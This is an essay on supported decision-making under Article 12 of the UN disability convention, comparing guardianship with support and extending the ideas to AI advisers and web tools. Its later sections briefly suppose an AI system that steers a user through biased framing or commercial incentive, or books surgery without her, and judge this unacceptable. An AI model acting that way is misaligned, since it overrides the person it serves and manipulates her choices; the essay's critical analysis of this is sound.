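# Supported decision-making from disability rights as a model for assistive AI

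## Article 12 and what it requires of support

In supported decision-making, a supporter helps an adult who has difficulty making decisions to understand, weigh or communicate a decision, but the adult still makes it. The adults who need this help include many people with intellectual disabilities, dementia or mental illness. Under the older arrangement, guardianship, a court or other authority appoints someone else to decide for the adult. The legal case for support rests mainly on Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD), which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2006. The drafters were arguing about guardians, relatives and friends, but the problem of how to help with a decision without taking it over also arises for AI systems that advise people or act for them.

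Suppose that Ruth, a woman with an intellectual disability, has found an apartment she likes but cannot understand the lease. Under full ("plenary") guardianship, her signature would usually have no legal effect. Her guardian would read the lease, judge whether the apartment was good for her, and sign or refuse. Series and Nilsson (2018), in *Article 12 CRPD*, describe a milder version, partial guardianship, in which the person typically keeps control of small everyday transactions and the guardian takes over other decisions. Ruth could then buy her groceries but probably not rent a home.

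With support, Ruth signs the lease herself. The landlord supplies a plain-language version, and her brother, whom she picked for the job, goes through the rent, the deposit and the notice period with her and helps her put her questions to the landlord. If he thinks the place is too expensive, he can tell her so, but she can still sign. Once she does, the lease binds her as it would any other tenant.

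Guardianship is common, but rates vary widely between countries. *Legal Capacity and Supported Decision-Making* (Latimier, 2023) cites an estimate of about one million people without legal capacity in the Council of Europe region. Figures published in 2013 ranged from 48 people under guardianship per 100,000 in Ireland to 596 in Hungary. Disability rates are unlikely to differ twelvefold between two European countries, so much of that gap must come from law and custom.

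### Legal capacity and mental capacity

Article 12 has five paragraphs. In summary:

1. People with disabilities are persons before the law, everywhere.
2. They have legal capacity in every area of life, on the same basis as anyone else.
3. States must give them access to the support they may need to exercise it.
4. States must provide safeguards against abuse. Any measure that bears on legal capacity has to respect the person's "rights, will and preferences", stay free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, fit the person's circumstances, last as short a time as possible, and come up for regular review by an independent authority or court.
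5. States must secure their equal right to own and inherit property, run their own finances and get loans and mortgages, and must protect them from arbitrary loss of property.

The words "guardianship" and "substitute decision-making" appear in none of them, an omission that has kept lawyers arguing ever since.

Legal capacity is the central term in Article 12. *General comment No. 1* (2014), by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the treaty, divides it into legal standing (the ability to hold rights and duties) and legal agency (the power to act on them with legal effect). Laws often grant people with disabilities standing but withhold agency. Ruth, for example, may own a house but find that no one treats her sale of it as valid. Mental capacity means a person's decision-making skills, which vary from person to person and with the setting.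 In the committee's interpretation, weak skills are a reason to offer support but never to take away legal capacity.

Article 12 has a precedent in the UN convention on discrimination against women. Series and Nilsson note that this was the only earlier UN human rights treaty to use the term "legal capacity", and that it did so because many women could not own property or sign contracts without the consent of a husband or male relative. The remedy was to give women the same legal capacity as men, without testing their ability to make contracts.

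### Three grounds for taking capacity away

When the committee read countries' reports, it found that most governments had treated mental capacity and legal capacity as the same thing, so that people with poor decision-making skills lost the legal power to decide. It distinguished three methods of removing that power. Under a status approach, a diagnosis is enough. Under an outcome approach, officials look at the decision itself, and a choice with bad consequences, such as an apartment that takes most of Ruth's income, counts against her. Under a functional approach, they assess how she decides by asking whether she can understand what the lease commits her to and use or weigh that information.

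The Mental Capacity Act 2005 of England and Wales, a widely copied example of the functional approach, tests whether a person can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Defenders of this approach argue that such a test examines the process of deciding without judging the person's values. They add that anyone can fail it, including a patient with delirium or someone who has drunk too much.

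The committee objected that officials apply functional tests to people with disabilities in a discriminatory way, and that the tests depend on an assessor being able to see into the workings of another mind. Series and Nilsson expand on the first objection. A drunk person loses the power to decide for a night, but the campaigners for Article 12 worried about institutions, forced treatment and guardianship, which people without disabilities rarely face. People who depend on others for care also make their decisions where others can see them, so a social worker may notice Ruth's foolish choice but not her neighbor's. The objection about discrimination seems stronger. The one about other minds is harder to sustain because the committee itself wants others to interpret a person's wishes when they are unclear.

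### What the committee expects of support

Paragraph 17 of the general comment sets the basic limit that support "should never amount to substitute decision-making". Within that limit, the committee allows almost any form of support. A person might choose trusted people to help with certain kinds of decision, or want only peer support, advocacy or help with communication. A bank that explains its account terms in understandable language also counts as giving support. People may refuse support if they don't want it.

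Planning ahead is also a form of support. A person can write down her will and preferences for a time when she may be unable to communicate them, and she decides when the document takes effect and when it lapses. No assessment of her mental capacity may trigger it. The written instruction may, however, conflict with what she wants at the time. *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons With Disabilities* (2019) defends letting the advance instruction prevail in a mental health crisis if the person cannot give valid consent even with support. But this brings back the capacity test that the committee wanted to eliminate.

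Under paragraph 24, one aim of support is to build a person's confidence and skills so that she can manage with less of it later, if she wishes. States must train people who receive support to judge when they need less. Series and Nilsson recount that this idea had already come up in the negotiations, when the chair asked the International Disability Caucus, the coalition of disability organizations at the talks, whether "100 per cent support" was really substitution. Its representative replied that 100 per cent would become 99, then 98, and so on. That is hard to believe as a forecast for everyone, since some impairments get worse, but it gives supporters a clear enough direction for their work. If Ruth wanted to learn, and her brother handles her second lease exactly as he handled the first, he has missed part of what support is for.

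Paragraph 29 lists what the committee thinks any support regime must contain. Support must be available to everyone, including people with high support needs and people whose way of communicating is understood by very few others. It must cost the person little or nothing. It must not depend on a mental capacity assessment, and receiving it must not be grounds for limiting the person's right to vote, marry or consent to treatment.

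A supporter differs from a guardian mainly in who controls the relationship, though. The person chooses the supporter, and the law must offer a way to recognize that choice, which some countries do through supported decision-making agreements. Third parties such as Ruth's landlord need a way to verify the supporter's identity, and to challenge him if they believe he is not following her will and preferences. She can refuse support, change it or end it at any time.

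Ruth can also choose badly, and protection from undue influence has to leave room for what paragraph 22 calls "the right to take risks and make mistakes". The committee defined undue influence by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation between supporter and person. The definition excludes ordinary influence, as it must, since nobody can explain a lease without influencing the reader. Series and Nilsson point out that the safeguard must respect a person's will even when undue influence has made their expressed will a poor guide to what they want, as it would be if Ruth's brother had frightened her into signing. Doctrines such as duress can undo the lease afterwards but do little to prevent it, and they may not help at all if Ruth does not see the pressure and nobody else can act for her.

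### "And" becomes "or"

A ban on substitution needs a definition of substitution. The committee gave three marks in paragraph 27:

- The person loses legal capacity, even if only for a single decision.
- Someone other than the person can appoint the decision-maker, and can do so against her will.
- The decision-maker goes by what others believe to be her objective "best interests" instead of her own will and preferences.

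The 2014 text joined these marks with "and", so a regime apparently had to show all of them. In January 2018 the committee issued a correction, *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018), which replaced "and" with "or", so any one mark is now enough. *CRPD corrections and updates*, on the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, called the step unusual and noted that the new wording covers a much wider group of laws, but said the committee had undoubtedly meant this all along.

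Suppose a court appoints a representative for Ruth over her objection but orders him to follow her will and preferences in everything. Under the old wording, a government could argue that this was not substitution because the best-interests mark was missing. Under the corrected wording, the forced appointment alone makes it substitution. So does a helper's deciding by his own idea of Ruth's good, even if she chose him freely. The marks concern guardianship law, though one could also apply them to what people delegate to AI agents. Latimier quotes the old version, and *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons With Disabilities* (2020) repeats it, so anyone who meets the definition second-hand should check whether it joins the marks with "and" or "or".

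Series and Nilsson read even the corrected definition as allowing some decisions by a proxy whose appointment is not against the person's will and who acts on the best interpretation of her will and preferences.

### Best interests, substituted judgment and best interpretation

Suppose Ruth has had a stroke and cannot communicate, and her lease is up for renewal. Someone who applies a best interests standard compares the rent, the stairs and the distance to the hospital. Someone who applies substituted judgment tries to work out what Ruth would have chosen, and remembers how fond she was of the street. The Australian Law Reform Commission classes both as substitute decision-making. The committee replaces best interests with the "best interpretation of will and preferences" when significant efforts have failed to establish what an adult wants. Under that standard, the decision-maker would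 also start from Ruth's fondness for the street.

English law has brought the standards closer together. According to Finnerty and Laing (2022), in *Best interests, benefit, will and preference*, best interests once meant mainly the doctor's professional judgment. The 2005 Act requires decision-makers to consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. *Can 'Best Interests' derail the trolley?* (2016) even calls the contrast with substituted judgment a false dichotomy. But a duty to consider someone's wishes is weaker than a duty to follow them, so the committee's complaint still applies.

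Substituted judgment and best interpretation are even more similar. Donnelly (2016), in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*, expects best interpretation to work, some of the time, broadly like the substituted judgment standard used in the United States since the 1970s. Under both standards, the decision-maker considers the same evidence of the person's values and faces much the same question, so neither can guide the decision if she has left no such evidence. The decision-maker can presume that most people want to be warm, well fed and respectfully treated, but that will not settle a hard medical choice. Donnelly fears that the decision-maker will then exercise power and call it interpretation. Without evidence of the person's values, the ALRC would fall back on her human rights.

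Substituted judgment and best interpretation differ in whom they cover. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* (2026) explains that substituted judgment presupposes that the person has been, or will be, competent enough to form autonomous desires. The committee set no such condition for best interpretation, so that standard also covers people with profound lifelong disabilities.

Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, sees a further difference in the word "best", which he argues should not mean merely "most accurate", because asking people what they want can change what they want. In his example, a man who has no idea what to eat hears that it has been a long time since they had fish, and now he wants fish. That influence is harmless, but a carer might ask a dependent person "are you really sure?" only when that person acts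 independently. The person may eventually have no wish for independence, and the carer can report this accurately. Skowron would therefore judge the process too, against the full set of rights in the treaty. His reading is persuasive, but the committee has given little guidance on what it means by "best interpretation". In the hardest cases, supporters also reason about what the person would say if she could communicate, which is very close to substituted judgment.

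### Does Article 12 forbid all substitution?

The negotiators deliberately left open whether Article 12 permits substituted decision-making. Many states wanted to keep it for exceptional cases, while the disability coalition insisted on abolishing it. Amita Dhanda, who took part in the negotiations, compared the compromise that became paragraph 4 to a periscope in which each side could see what it wanted.

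The committee holds that states must abolish substitute decision-making altogether, and that adding a support scheme alongside guardianship is not enough. Its main argument is that all people have legal capacity equally because they are human, so removing it on grounds connected with disability is discrimination. It also argues that people who lose legal capacity have often lost the right to vote, marry, refuse treatment or live where they choose. Evidence about guardianship supports its position, as Series and Nilsson find compelling evidence of grave abuses, including guardians who took people's assets. They also report disagreement among those directly affected. Tina Minkowitz, who represented users and survivors of psychiatry in the drafting group, has said she would prefer death to more forced psychiatry. Another survivor activist, Anne Plumb, objects less to intervention itself than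 to the kind people get.

Among the critics, the Essex Autonomy Project argued, in a report that Finnerty and Laing summarize, that nothing in the treaty expressly abolishes substituted decision-making or best interests. It also argued that a person's other rights count, because paragraph 4 refers to "rights, will and preferences". Donnelly adds that support will sometimes be inadequate, because money runs short or because trust takes longer to build than the decision allows. She would let will and preferences govern most decisions but keep an openly acknowledged power to decide for the person in a restricted number of cases.

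Much of the argument is about hard cases. The book *Mental Capacity, Dignity and Human Rights*, which defends substitution as a last resort, discusses Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay. Sesha loves Beethoven and forms deep relationships, but she cannot speak, and when she is ill even her mother cannot tell what hurts. Supporters of abolition answer that someone can make a "facilitated decision" for her, based on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, and that this counts as support. Donnelly calls this subterfuge and wants the law to acknowledge that another person is deciding. Much of this disagreement seems to be about words, since both sides accept that someone else will in fact decide. *Support for decision-making guidance in England* (2025) reports that an Australian royal commission and the British Medical Association have both rejected a strict line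 between supported and substituted decisions.

Jess's case is harder. She is 76, has advanced dementia and lives with her son, whom she has always favored. He locks her in the laundry to stop her wandering, and the police find her malnourished and soiled. She does not object. The police can stop him from confining and starving her without restricting her legal capacity, so this part of the response needs no guardian. But if Jess then wants to go back to him, someone must either let her or overrule her. Paragraph 29 gives third parties a way to challenge the son but does not resolve whether she should be allowed to return.

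Series and Nilsson offer a case closer to Ruth's. A tenant wants to keep her apartment but spend her income on things other than rent. If talking does not resolve this, the state can respect her refusal to pay and risk her becoming homeless, or empower someone to pay the landlord against her wishes. They find no clear answer in the Convention, but suggest asking whether it would be reasonable to impose the same restriction on a tenant without a disability.

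On ratifying, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and other states declared that they understood Article 12 to permit substitute decision-making or guardianship. Hoffman, Sritharan and Tejpar (2016), in *Is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Impacting Mental Health Laws ...?*, suggested that Canada's reservation may be the main obstacle to implementing the treaty there. Ireland made a similar declaration in 2018 and reserved the right to keep substitute arrangements, with safeguards, in case Article 12 turned out to require their elimination. These statements are evidence that states never agreed to abolish substitute decision-making, but they also suggest that the governments were unsure of their reading, since a government sure of it would have had less need for a reservation.

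The critics have the stronger argument about the wording, since the negotiators discussed a ban on guardianship but did not write one. The committee's case is stronger when it rests on what equality requires. There is wide agreement that paragraph 3 obliges states to provide support, so most of what the committee expects of a supporter can apply whichever side is right about guardianship.

The committee has not softened its position. The International Disability Alliance's *Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations* (2025) reproduces ten reviews from that year, and the committee found fault under Article 12 in every one. Viet Nam had taken no action to replace guardianship. In the Dominican Republic, banks classed blind customers as illiterate and made them bring witnesses. Richer countries with support schemes did little better. Finland has a supported decision-making service,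 but the committee criticized its limited scope and the large numbers of people still under guardianship. Canada has well-established models of support, yet substitute decision-making prevails in all its jurisdictions, and the committee objected that British Columbia's rules on "deemed consent" to mental health care go beyond even Canada's own reservation. The committee also told the European Union to stop trying to bring member states into the 2000 Hague Convention on the protection of adults, under which countries recognize one another's substitute decision-making measures.

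## Human supporters: agreements, evidence and two theories of the role

American states recognize support mainly through the supported decision-making agreement, a short document in which an adult names supporters and lists the help they may give. The United States signed the CRPD in 2009 but never ratified it, so these agreements rest on state law. In 2015 Texas passed the first statute recognizing them, and by late 2024 eighteen states and the District of Columbia had such statutes.

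### How an agreement works

Jack, an invented patient in a bioethics debate about supported decision-making agreements, is an oncologist with mild cognitive impairment, which his physician attributes to Alzheimer's disease. He still runs his own affairs but expects to need more help. His husband has died and he is estranged from his siblings, so he picks two friends, Yolanda to help with money and Michael to help with housing. They go to meetings with him, write up what people said, and explain the main facts again when he has to choose. Under the same agreement, a friend could also sit in on his medical appointments, take notes and talk through the treatments with him, but Jack would still choose the treatment.

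Jack and his supporters sign the document, usually in front of witnesses. He does not have to be able to make every listed decision alone. Defenders of agreements argue that choosing a trusted friend takes less understanding than choosing between treatments, just as dying patients who can no longer weigh treatments may still be able to name someone to choose for them. This lowers the capacity test but does not abolish it, so it falls short of what the UN committee wants.

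The American Civil Liberties Union's sample *Supported Decision-Making Agreement* consists mostly of boxes to tick, covering choices from taking aspirin to having surgery, getting married and signing a lease. These choices can be specific. In a completed example published by DBHDS, Virginia's agency for behavioral health and developmental services, Sam lets supporters see medical records, make appointments and help with decisions about surgery, but not help choose when to go to the doctor. A Georgia form, the *I DECIDE Supported Decision Making Agreement* (2026), adds methods of support, such as extra time or a description of the good and bad things that could happen, and has space to list what supporters must not do. Those who sign it accept that "we will discuss and I will decide".

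Under a typical statute, a supporter may collect information (including medical records, if the person signs a release), explain the options and communicate the person's decision, but may not make it. In Texas, a clinician who receives a copy of the agreement must rely on it, and most statutes protect people from lawsuits if they rely on an agreement in good faith. In *Supported Decision-Making* (Kennedy, 2024), Morgan Whitlatch, a lawyer at the Center for Public Representation, says that since July 2024 the US health department has listed supported decision-making among the changes to ordinary practice that a provider may have to make to avoid disability discrimination.

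A supported decision-making agreement gives the person few new legal rights, because an adult without a guardian already had the right to decide and to ask friends for help. Most statutes add only a right to confidentiality, which supporters must respect. In practice, though, doctors, banks and landlords may stop insisting on a guardian. Whitlatch and Diller (2022), in *Supported Decision-Making*, describe Dolores, a former government translator in Washington who fell behind on her rent in 2015. Her landlord would consider a payment plan only if a court appointed a guardian or conservator. She agreed, and lost control of her health care and daily affairs as well as her money. In 2018 she became the first older adult in the District to have a guardianship ended in favor of supported decision-making.

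### Evidence from pilots and surveys

In *Supported Decision-Making*, Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell (2013) made the first systematic assessment of the case for support. They found almost no evidence on how supporters and the people they help reach decisions, how the relationship affects those people, or whether the decisions are good. There is more research now, but most studies are small and have no comparison group.

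Vásquez Encalada, Bialik and Stober (2021), in *Supported Decision Making in South America*, reviewed three pilots that ran between 2015 and 2019, with 23 people in Colombia, 20 in Peru and 16 in Argentina. About half had intellectual disabilities and the rest had psychosocial disabilities, which are connected with mental illness. Staff helped participants set out their goals and identify people who could support them. The evaluations of the Colombian and Peruvian pilots relied on interviews and, in Colombia, observation. Some Colombian participants began to speak up more, and Peruvians with intellectual disabilities reported more autonomy. But participants in Peru made few decisions with legal consequences, and the Colombian report did not address such decisions. This is a weakness in the evidence, because the model is built around legal capacity. None of the three pilots included people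 with higher support needs.

In *Collaborative Supported Decision Making*, Mewett, Demir and colleagues (2024) describe a course they gave to six people in Queensland, Australia, who were already under guardianship. They surveyed five of the six before and after. On a five-point scale, average confidence in deciding with the right support rose from 3.6 to 4.5, and the score for considering good and bad outcomes rose from 2.6 to 3.75. The score for following a process when deciding fell from 2.8 to 2.25, perhaps because people had not known there was a process until the course described one. With only five people surveyed, these averages mean little, but one participant, K.C., took a portfolio of past decisions to the state tribunal, which ended the guardianship.

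The largest recent program is in Minnesota, where the state paid five organizations to offer support. According to the Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Supported Decision Making in Minnesota* (2025), the organizations provided direct services to 567 people over 15 months. They helped 71 people to set up a less restrictive alternative to guardianship, regain rights under an existing guardianship or end one. Alternatives in Minnesota include health care directives, so the 71 are not all cases of supported decision-making. The evaluators wrote that their design could not measure the program's impact, and they did not report on wellbeing or satisfaction. They also summarized earlier pilots, in which many participants reported feeling more confident and more in control of their lives.

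Kennedy's article is the only one of these sources that compares people who have support with people who have guardians. It includes Carli Friedman's analysis of about 6,000 interviews with people with disabilities from 2016 to 2023. Compared with people under full guardianship, those with "assisted decision-making" were more likely to be safe, free from abuse and neglect, and respected. They were also 1.8 times more likely to be connected to natural support networks, such as family and friends. These differences remained after Friedman controlled for demographics and support needs. People who decided independently did better still on several measures, and people with assistance were 1.5 times less likely than this group to choose where and with whom they lived.

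The comparison does not isolate the effect of support, because its "assisted decision-making" category includes limited guardianship. Causation may also run the other way, since a person needs trusted friends or relatives to have supporters, and someone without them is more likely to end up with a guardian. Friedman concluded that moving people out of full guardianship would significantly improve their lives, which may well be true, but this correlation cannot establish it.

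### Hidden pressure and liability

Kohn and her co-authors also warned that support might disempower people or leave them more open to manipulation, coercion or abuse. Support is attractive because the decision legally remains the person's own, but this also creates the danger. If a guardian sells Jack's house, the sale is the guardian's act and a court can ask for an explanation, but if Jack sells it after a month of nudging from Yolanda, the sale is legally his own and the paperwork doesn't mention the nudging.

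State legislatures have made this worry more pressing. Only a few states hold supporters to a fiduciary standard, the strict duty of loyalty and care that trustees owe. Many instead limit the care a supporter must take, and North Dakota bars the supported person from suing a supporter for negligence. Some states let a supporter enforce the person's decision without the person's involvement or consent, and states often restrict how the person may revoke the agreement. Legislators presumably feared that relatives would not volunteer and that banks would not cooperate. Jack could therefore lose money through Yolanda's carelessness and have no claim against her, or against the bank that relied on the agreement in good faith.

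Advocates reply that guardians also exploit people, and have more power to do so. In *Research on Supported Decision Making*, Disability Rights Texas points to growing evidence that a team of supporters lowers the risk of abuse. Whitlatch and Diller accept that concerns about exploitation and undue influence are legitimate, and want safeguards written into the agreement. Texas already requires anyone who knows of an agreement and suspects abuse to report their suspicion. Jussien and Olsson (2025), writing for the advocacy group Inclusion Europe, argue in *Supported decision-making* that removing a person's legal capacity is not a safeguard, and that housing and consumer protection law can deal with many of the serious risks. They admit that poorly trained supporters sometimes overstep and decide for the person.

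The advocates are right that the risk of abuse is no argument for guardianship. But this does not justify the liability rules, because the case for support does not depend on shielding careless or disloyal supporters from lawsuits. A state could forgive honest mistakes by unpaid friends and still impose a duty of loyalty.

### Agreements and progressive decline

Jack's agreement will work less well as his illness advances. At some point, Yolanda will explain the same contract three times and Jack will understand it no better than he did after the first. Diller (2025), in *Decision-Making Supports and Cognitive Decline*, argues that the agreements in state statutes do not fully fit people with dementia, who need a different and broader range of supports.

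Some laws deal with this by giving the supporter power to decide. In Delaware and Utah, a person who has supported a patient gets priority as the surrogate for health care decisions if the patient loses capacity without having appointed anyone. Ireland has a "co-decision-maker", who must go along with the person's wishes unless serious harm is reasonably foreseeable. That exception gives the co-decision-maker a veto, which the UN committee would call substitution. Diller instead proposes an earlier planning process that records the person's values and combines supported decision-making with advance directives. Jack could record now how he feels about surgery or a nursing home, so that his friends could use this to guide them later. Diller would also expand services that divert people from guardianship.

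Dementia can also leave people with fewer potential supporters. For *A Real Bucket of Worms*, Sinclair, Gersbach and colleagues (2019) held 36 interviews in Australia with 25 people with mild or moderate dementia and 32 family members. Many described making decisions together as a family over time. Tony, who was 67 and had dementia, called the illness "a problem that you and I have". But one couple said many friends had dropped away after the diagnosis, and Josie, 75, had lost confidence in herself, probably because of how other people reacted. The interviews describe how families experience these decisions but cannot show whether support improves them, and the study did not compare support with guardianship.

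A German trial may be more informative. In *Project DECIDE II*, Athanasiadi, Thyrian and colleagues (2025) plan to recruit 150 people with mild cognitive disorder or mild to moderate dementia by January 2027. A specialist nurse will visit all of them at home and offer a randomly chosen group help with advance care decisions. The help begins with an interview about the person's values and uses plain language, keyword lists and cards for ranking priorities. The researchers will count how many people have valid advance documents at the end and measure the burden on relatives. This trial also compares support with good ordinary care rather than guardianship, but it will test something close to what Diller proposes.

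### Prosthesis or collaborator

The forms leave open how much of the thinking a supporter may do. Philosophers have given two main answers, both opposed to the approach a US appeals court took in *Doe v. District of Columbia* (2007). The patients had intellectual disabilities and had expressed clear wishes about surgery. The court held that because they had never had legal capacity, decisions should rest on a good-faith view of their best interests rather than on their wishes.

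In 2009 Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis compared the supporter to a prosthetic limb. A prosthetic leg does some of the work of a missing leg, and a supporter's reasoning can likewise do part or all of a person's thinking without replacing her ideas with the supporter's. They wanted supporters to keep their own personality out of the result, have no personal stake in the role, and simulate the thinking the person would have done alone. They compared this to sprinting, where a running blade is acceptable because its user still runs, but wheels are not.

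McCarthy and Howard (2023), in *Supported Decision-Making*, answer that nobody loses, as someone would in a race, if Ruth decides better with an unusual kind of help, and that people without disabilities routinely decide with friends and doctors. A person may also trust a supporter because the supporter knows her and cares how her life goes, which is what Silvers and Francis would have the supporter set aside. McCarthy and Howard prefer the image of an octopus, whose arms explore with some independence while the brain coordinates them.

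The limit they set is domination, an idea from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. A supporter dominates Ruth if he is able to redirect or block decisions that are rightly hers without regard to her concerns, even if he never does so. Her concerns make up what they call her evaluative perspective, which includes attachments, dislikes and habits as well as considered values, so people who do not speak can have one too. Ruth endorses a decision if it meets three conditions:

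- The supporter can justify it publicly in terms of her evaluative perspective.
- She has had the opportunity to contest both the decision and the supporter's authority.
- Nothing she does can be read as contesting it.

To secure this over time, she must also have regular chances to confirm the supporter, and she can reject him without giving a reason.

Suppose Ruth's doctor offers to replace her painful knee. She hates hospitals but misses walking to the market, and she cannot keep the risks, the recovery and the likely benefit in mind at once. On the prosthesis account, her brother keeps track of these for her. He compares the hospital stay with the walks, gives each the weight she would give it, and tells her which choice this favors. He does not tell her that he would choose the operation. On the non-domination account, he may tell her, and may suggest she talk to a neighbor who has had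 it done. He must then explain to Ruth and the surgeon why the operation fits what she cares about, and find out whether she objects. If she pushes the consent form away, there is no decision yet, even if his reasons are good.

The prosthesis account would give Ruth more protection from a brother who is sure he knows best, but he probably can't do what it demands. He has to choose which risk to mention first and how to describe the pain, and if he believes he is transparent, he is less likely to notice his own influence. The non-domination account has trouble with people who never object. If Ruth has learned not to contradict her brother, her silence is poor evidence that she agrees. McCarthy and Howard therefore want doctors, advocates or social workers to challenge a supporter whose reasons don't match what the person has expressed, though they would generally defer to the supporter if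 the disagreement can't be resolved. In a case like that of Jess, who did not object to the son who confined her, the person's protection would depend almost entirely on those outsiders.

McCarthy and Howard also face an objection about equality. Patients without disabilities can shut everyone else out and decide alone, but the non-domination account does not guarantee Ruth the same option. McCarthy and Howard concede this, but would rather everyone gave up the ideal of independent decisions. That is a lot to ask of people who have only recently won the right to decide. The Georgia form offers a simpler answer, since the person discusses the decision with supporters but makes it themselves. This works for anyone who can express a decision, so the non-domination account is most useful for those who cannot.

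A commentary in the same journal issue, *Supported Decision Making "Adaptive Suit" for Non-Dominating Mental Scaffolding* (2023), combines the two accounts in its title. Support is something the person wears, like a prosthesis, but it must not dominate them. The image is apt for people whose needs change. Jack would need more support as his memory fails, while Ruth might want less for her second lease than for her first.

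Both accounts were written for human supporters, so applying them to machines means extending them. The prosthesis account seems the more natural fit because software can't inherit from Ruth and doesn't need her gratitude. A paper notebook would easily meet its standard because it can't influence her with views of its own. A conversational AI system is a harder case because it selects and phrases what Ruth reads, its training may have biased it toward surgery or caution, and its maker may earn more from some choices than from others. The builder would have to remove all of these influences and have the system reason from Ruth's values alone. One rough test is whether two patients with opposite priorities get different suggestions from the same medical facts.

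Under the non-domination account, the machine could recommend the operation and argue for it, but its power would be restricted. Ruth would need reasons stated in terms of what she cares about, a chance to object before anything happened, and a way to dismiss the system without explaining herself. Someone else, such as the surgeon, would need a way to check its account of her wishes. An AI agent that could book the surgery without her would not be acceptable under this account, even with a spotless record, because domination depends on what a supporter could do. The same reasoning applies to the company that runs the system if it can change overnight how the system advises her, without giving her a say.

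## Web tools and AI for people with cognitive disabilities

UN documents on AI and disability deal mostly with decisions that AI systems make about people, such as whether to hire them, and hardly at all with AI that helps people make their own decisions. The most detailed is *Rights of persons with disabilities* (Quinn, 2021). Gerard Quinn was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on that subject, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. In a brief discussion of autonomy, he drew on Article 12 and wrote that consent must be informed, real and never assumed, and that profiling people without their knowledge puts their autonomy at stake. He then raised concerns about genetic testing and reproductive screening in the context of marriage and family life.

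One of Quinn's examples of profiling came from finance, where models had linked loan applicants' correct use of capital letters to lower credit risk. Someone like Ruth could be turned down over her spelling and never learn why. Quinn treated this as discrimination, but it also bears on the right to equal access to loans in Article 12(5).

Quinn did not recommend that AI support people's decisions. He wanted states to consider a moratorium on the riskiest systems, possibly including emotion recognition, and asked the UN committee to consider a general comment on AI. His closest suggestions were tools that flag when someone needs an accommodation, and research into uses of AI that would help implement the Convention. He also warned that care providers might use AI to replace human carers and leave people more isolated. The United Nations' *Leaving no one behind* (2025), a background note for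 a meeting of the Convention's member states, mentions that AI can give people with cognitive disabilities personalized help with daily tasks. Its overview of the relevant law covers accessibility, privacy and health, but not Article 12.

### Helpers on websites

Web designers have applied the model more directly. *Cognitive Accessibility Research Modules* (2026), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, includes a task force's early draft on supported decision-making online. The draft is dated 5 February 2026, and W3C has not endorsed it. The task force counts "human or technological assistance" as support, and sees two roles for technology. A website can let a human helper take part in a risky decision, for example by showing the helper a large purchase before it goes through. Technology can also do some of the helper's work, such as setting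 out the options in a plain-language table.

For the first role, users decide how much access a helper gets. Ruth could let her brother see what she does on a shopping site and receive alerts about risky activity, or only let him give advice. She could also let him cancel purchases, or make them wait for his approval. The task force left out parental controls because they typically don't respect the autonomy and dignity of adults.

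Ruth still makes the decision when her brother can only view orders and advise her, but letting him cancel or approve them gives him a veto, much like the one Irish law gives a co-decision-maker. Even though Ruth chose this setting, the UN committee would still call it substituted decision-making if her brother cancelled an order because he thought it foolish. The task force's own example is a user with bipolar disorder who wants to be left alone most of the time but might set a spending limit for manic episodes. This raises the separate question of whether people may authorize a block on their own later choices.

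Users may also want help with some subjects and privacy on others. In the draft's example, someone welcomes help with grocery shopping but doesn't want the helper to know they buy cigarettes. A site would therefore need separate permissions for each kind of purchase, since a helper who can open the whole order history could see the cigarette purchases.

The task force tells websites not to assume that helpers are honest. It suggests that sites regularly check that the user still wants the support and is not being coerced, and notify the user whenever a transaction goes through or is blocked. If a site can't do this, the task force thinks it may be better not to offer the feature. But without it, people who need help will probably share their passwords, and then the site can't tell who is buying.

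One of its examples of possible misuse is an elderly man who buys perfume for his aide. She may have pressured him, or he may be fond of her and want to give her a present. Asking him to confirm the purchase respects his choice better than blocking it, but does little good if she is standing next to him when the message arrives.

### Checks on understanding

The task force also suggests that websites check whether users understand what they are agreeing to. Instead of ticking a box, the user would answer a question about the terms, such as "Can I leave at any time?" The question is useful if a wrong answer brings up a clearer explanation. If a wrong answer ends the transaction, the website is running a functional test of mental capacity and denying legal agency to anyone who fails. It would be worse if the site tested only users who had turned on its accessibility features.

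The draft's principles also come close to a capacity test. They cover whether a person understands the options, applies the information to her own situation, reasons about the consequences and expresses a clear and consistent decision. These criteria resemble those in the English Mental Capacity Act. The draft's standard for consistency is strict, since a purchase made during a manic episode meets it only if the user would also want it afterwards. Many people without disabilities regret purchases, and shops don't check beforehand whether they will. The list is a sensible guide to what a helper might talk through with someone, but a website should not use it to decide whose orders to accept.

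### Two hotels

To show how layout can help, the task force compares two invented hotels. These are the main rows of its table, with its tick marks:

| | Hotel Smoliot | Hotel W3 Inn |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the trip | $440 ($110 a night) | $400 ($100 a night) |
| Accessible | ✓ Yes | Steps to some rooms |
| Breakfast | None | ✓ Included |
| Free wifi | ✓ Included | ✓ Included |
| Parking | Yes | No |
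| Guest rating | 3 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |
| Cancellation | Pay for two nights ($200) | ✓ Free until the day of arrival |

The table helps people who cannot keep all these facts in mind. If Ruth's knee hurts, she can see side by side that the W3 Inn has steps and that staying there would save her $40, and she can ask for a room on the ground floor.

But even this table nudges her toward the W3 Inn, which has three ticks. The Smoliot has two, only because its parking didn't get one, and someone who finds reading hard may well choose by counting ticks. The cancellation charge is also wrong, since two nights at $110 cost $220. Both are small slips in an early draft, but the missing tick shows that a layout can favor one option without anyone intending it.

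Any table will influence Ruth, just as her brother does when he explains a lease, so the useful test is whether the influence comes from what she has said she wants. If she has told the site that she can't manage stairs, it supports her by moving accessibility to the top and warning her about the W3 Inn. If it puts the W3 Inn first because that hotel pays a higher commission, it is steering her, even if every fact in the table is correct. Leaving out the Smoliot's cancellation charge would be deception, which the UN committee counts as a sign of undue influence. A label such as "best for you" is harder to judge because it could be based on Ruth's knee or on the commission, and she can't tell which unless the site gives its reason.

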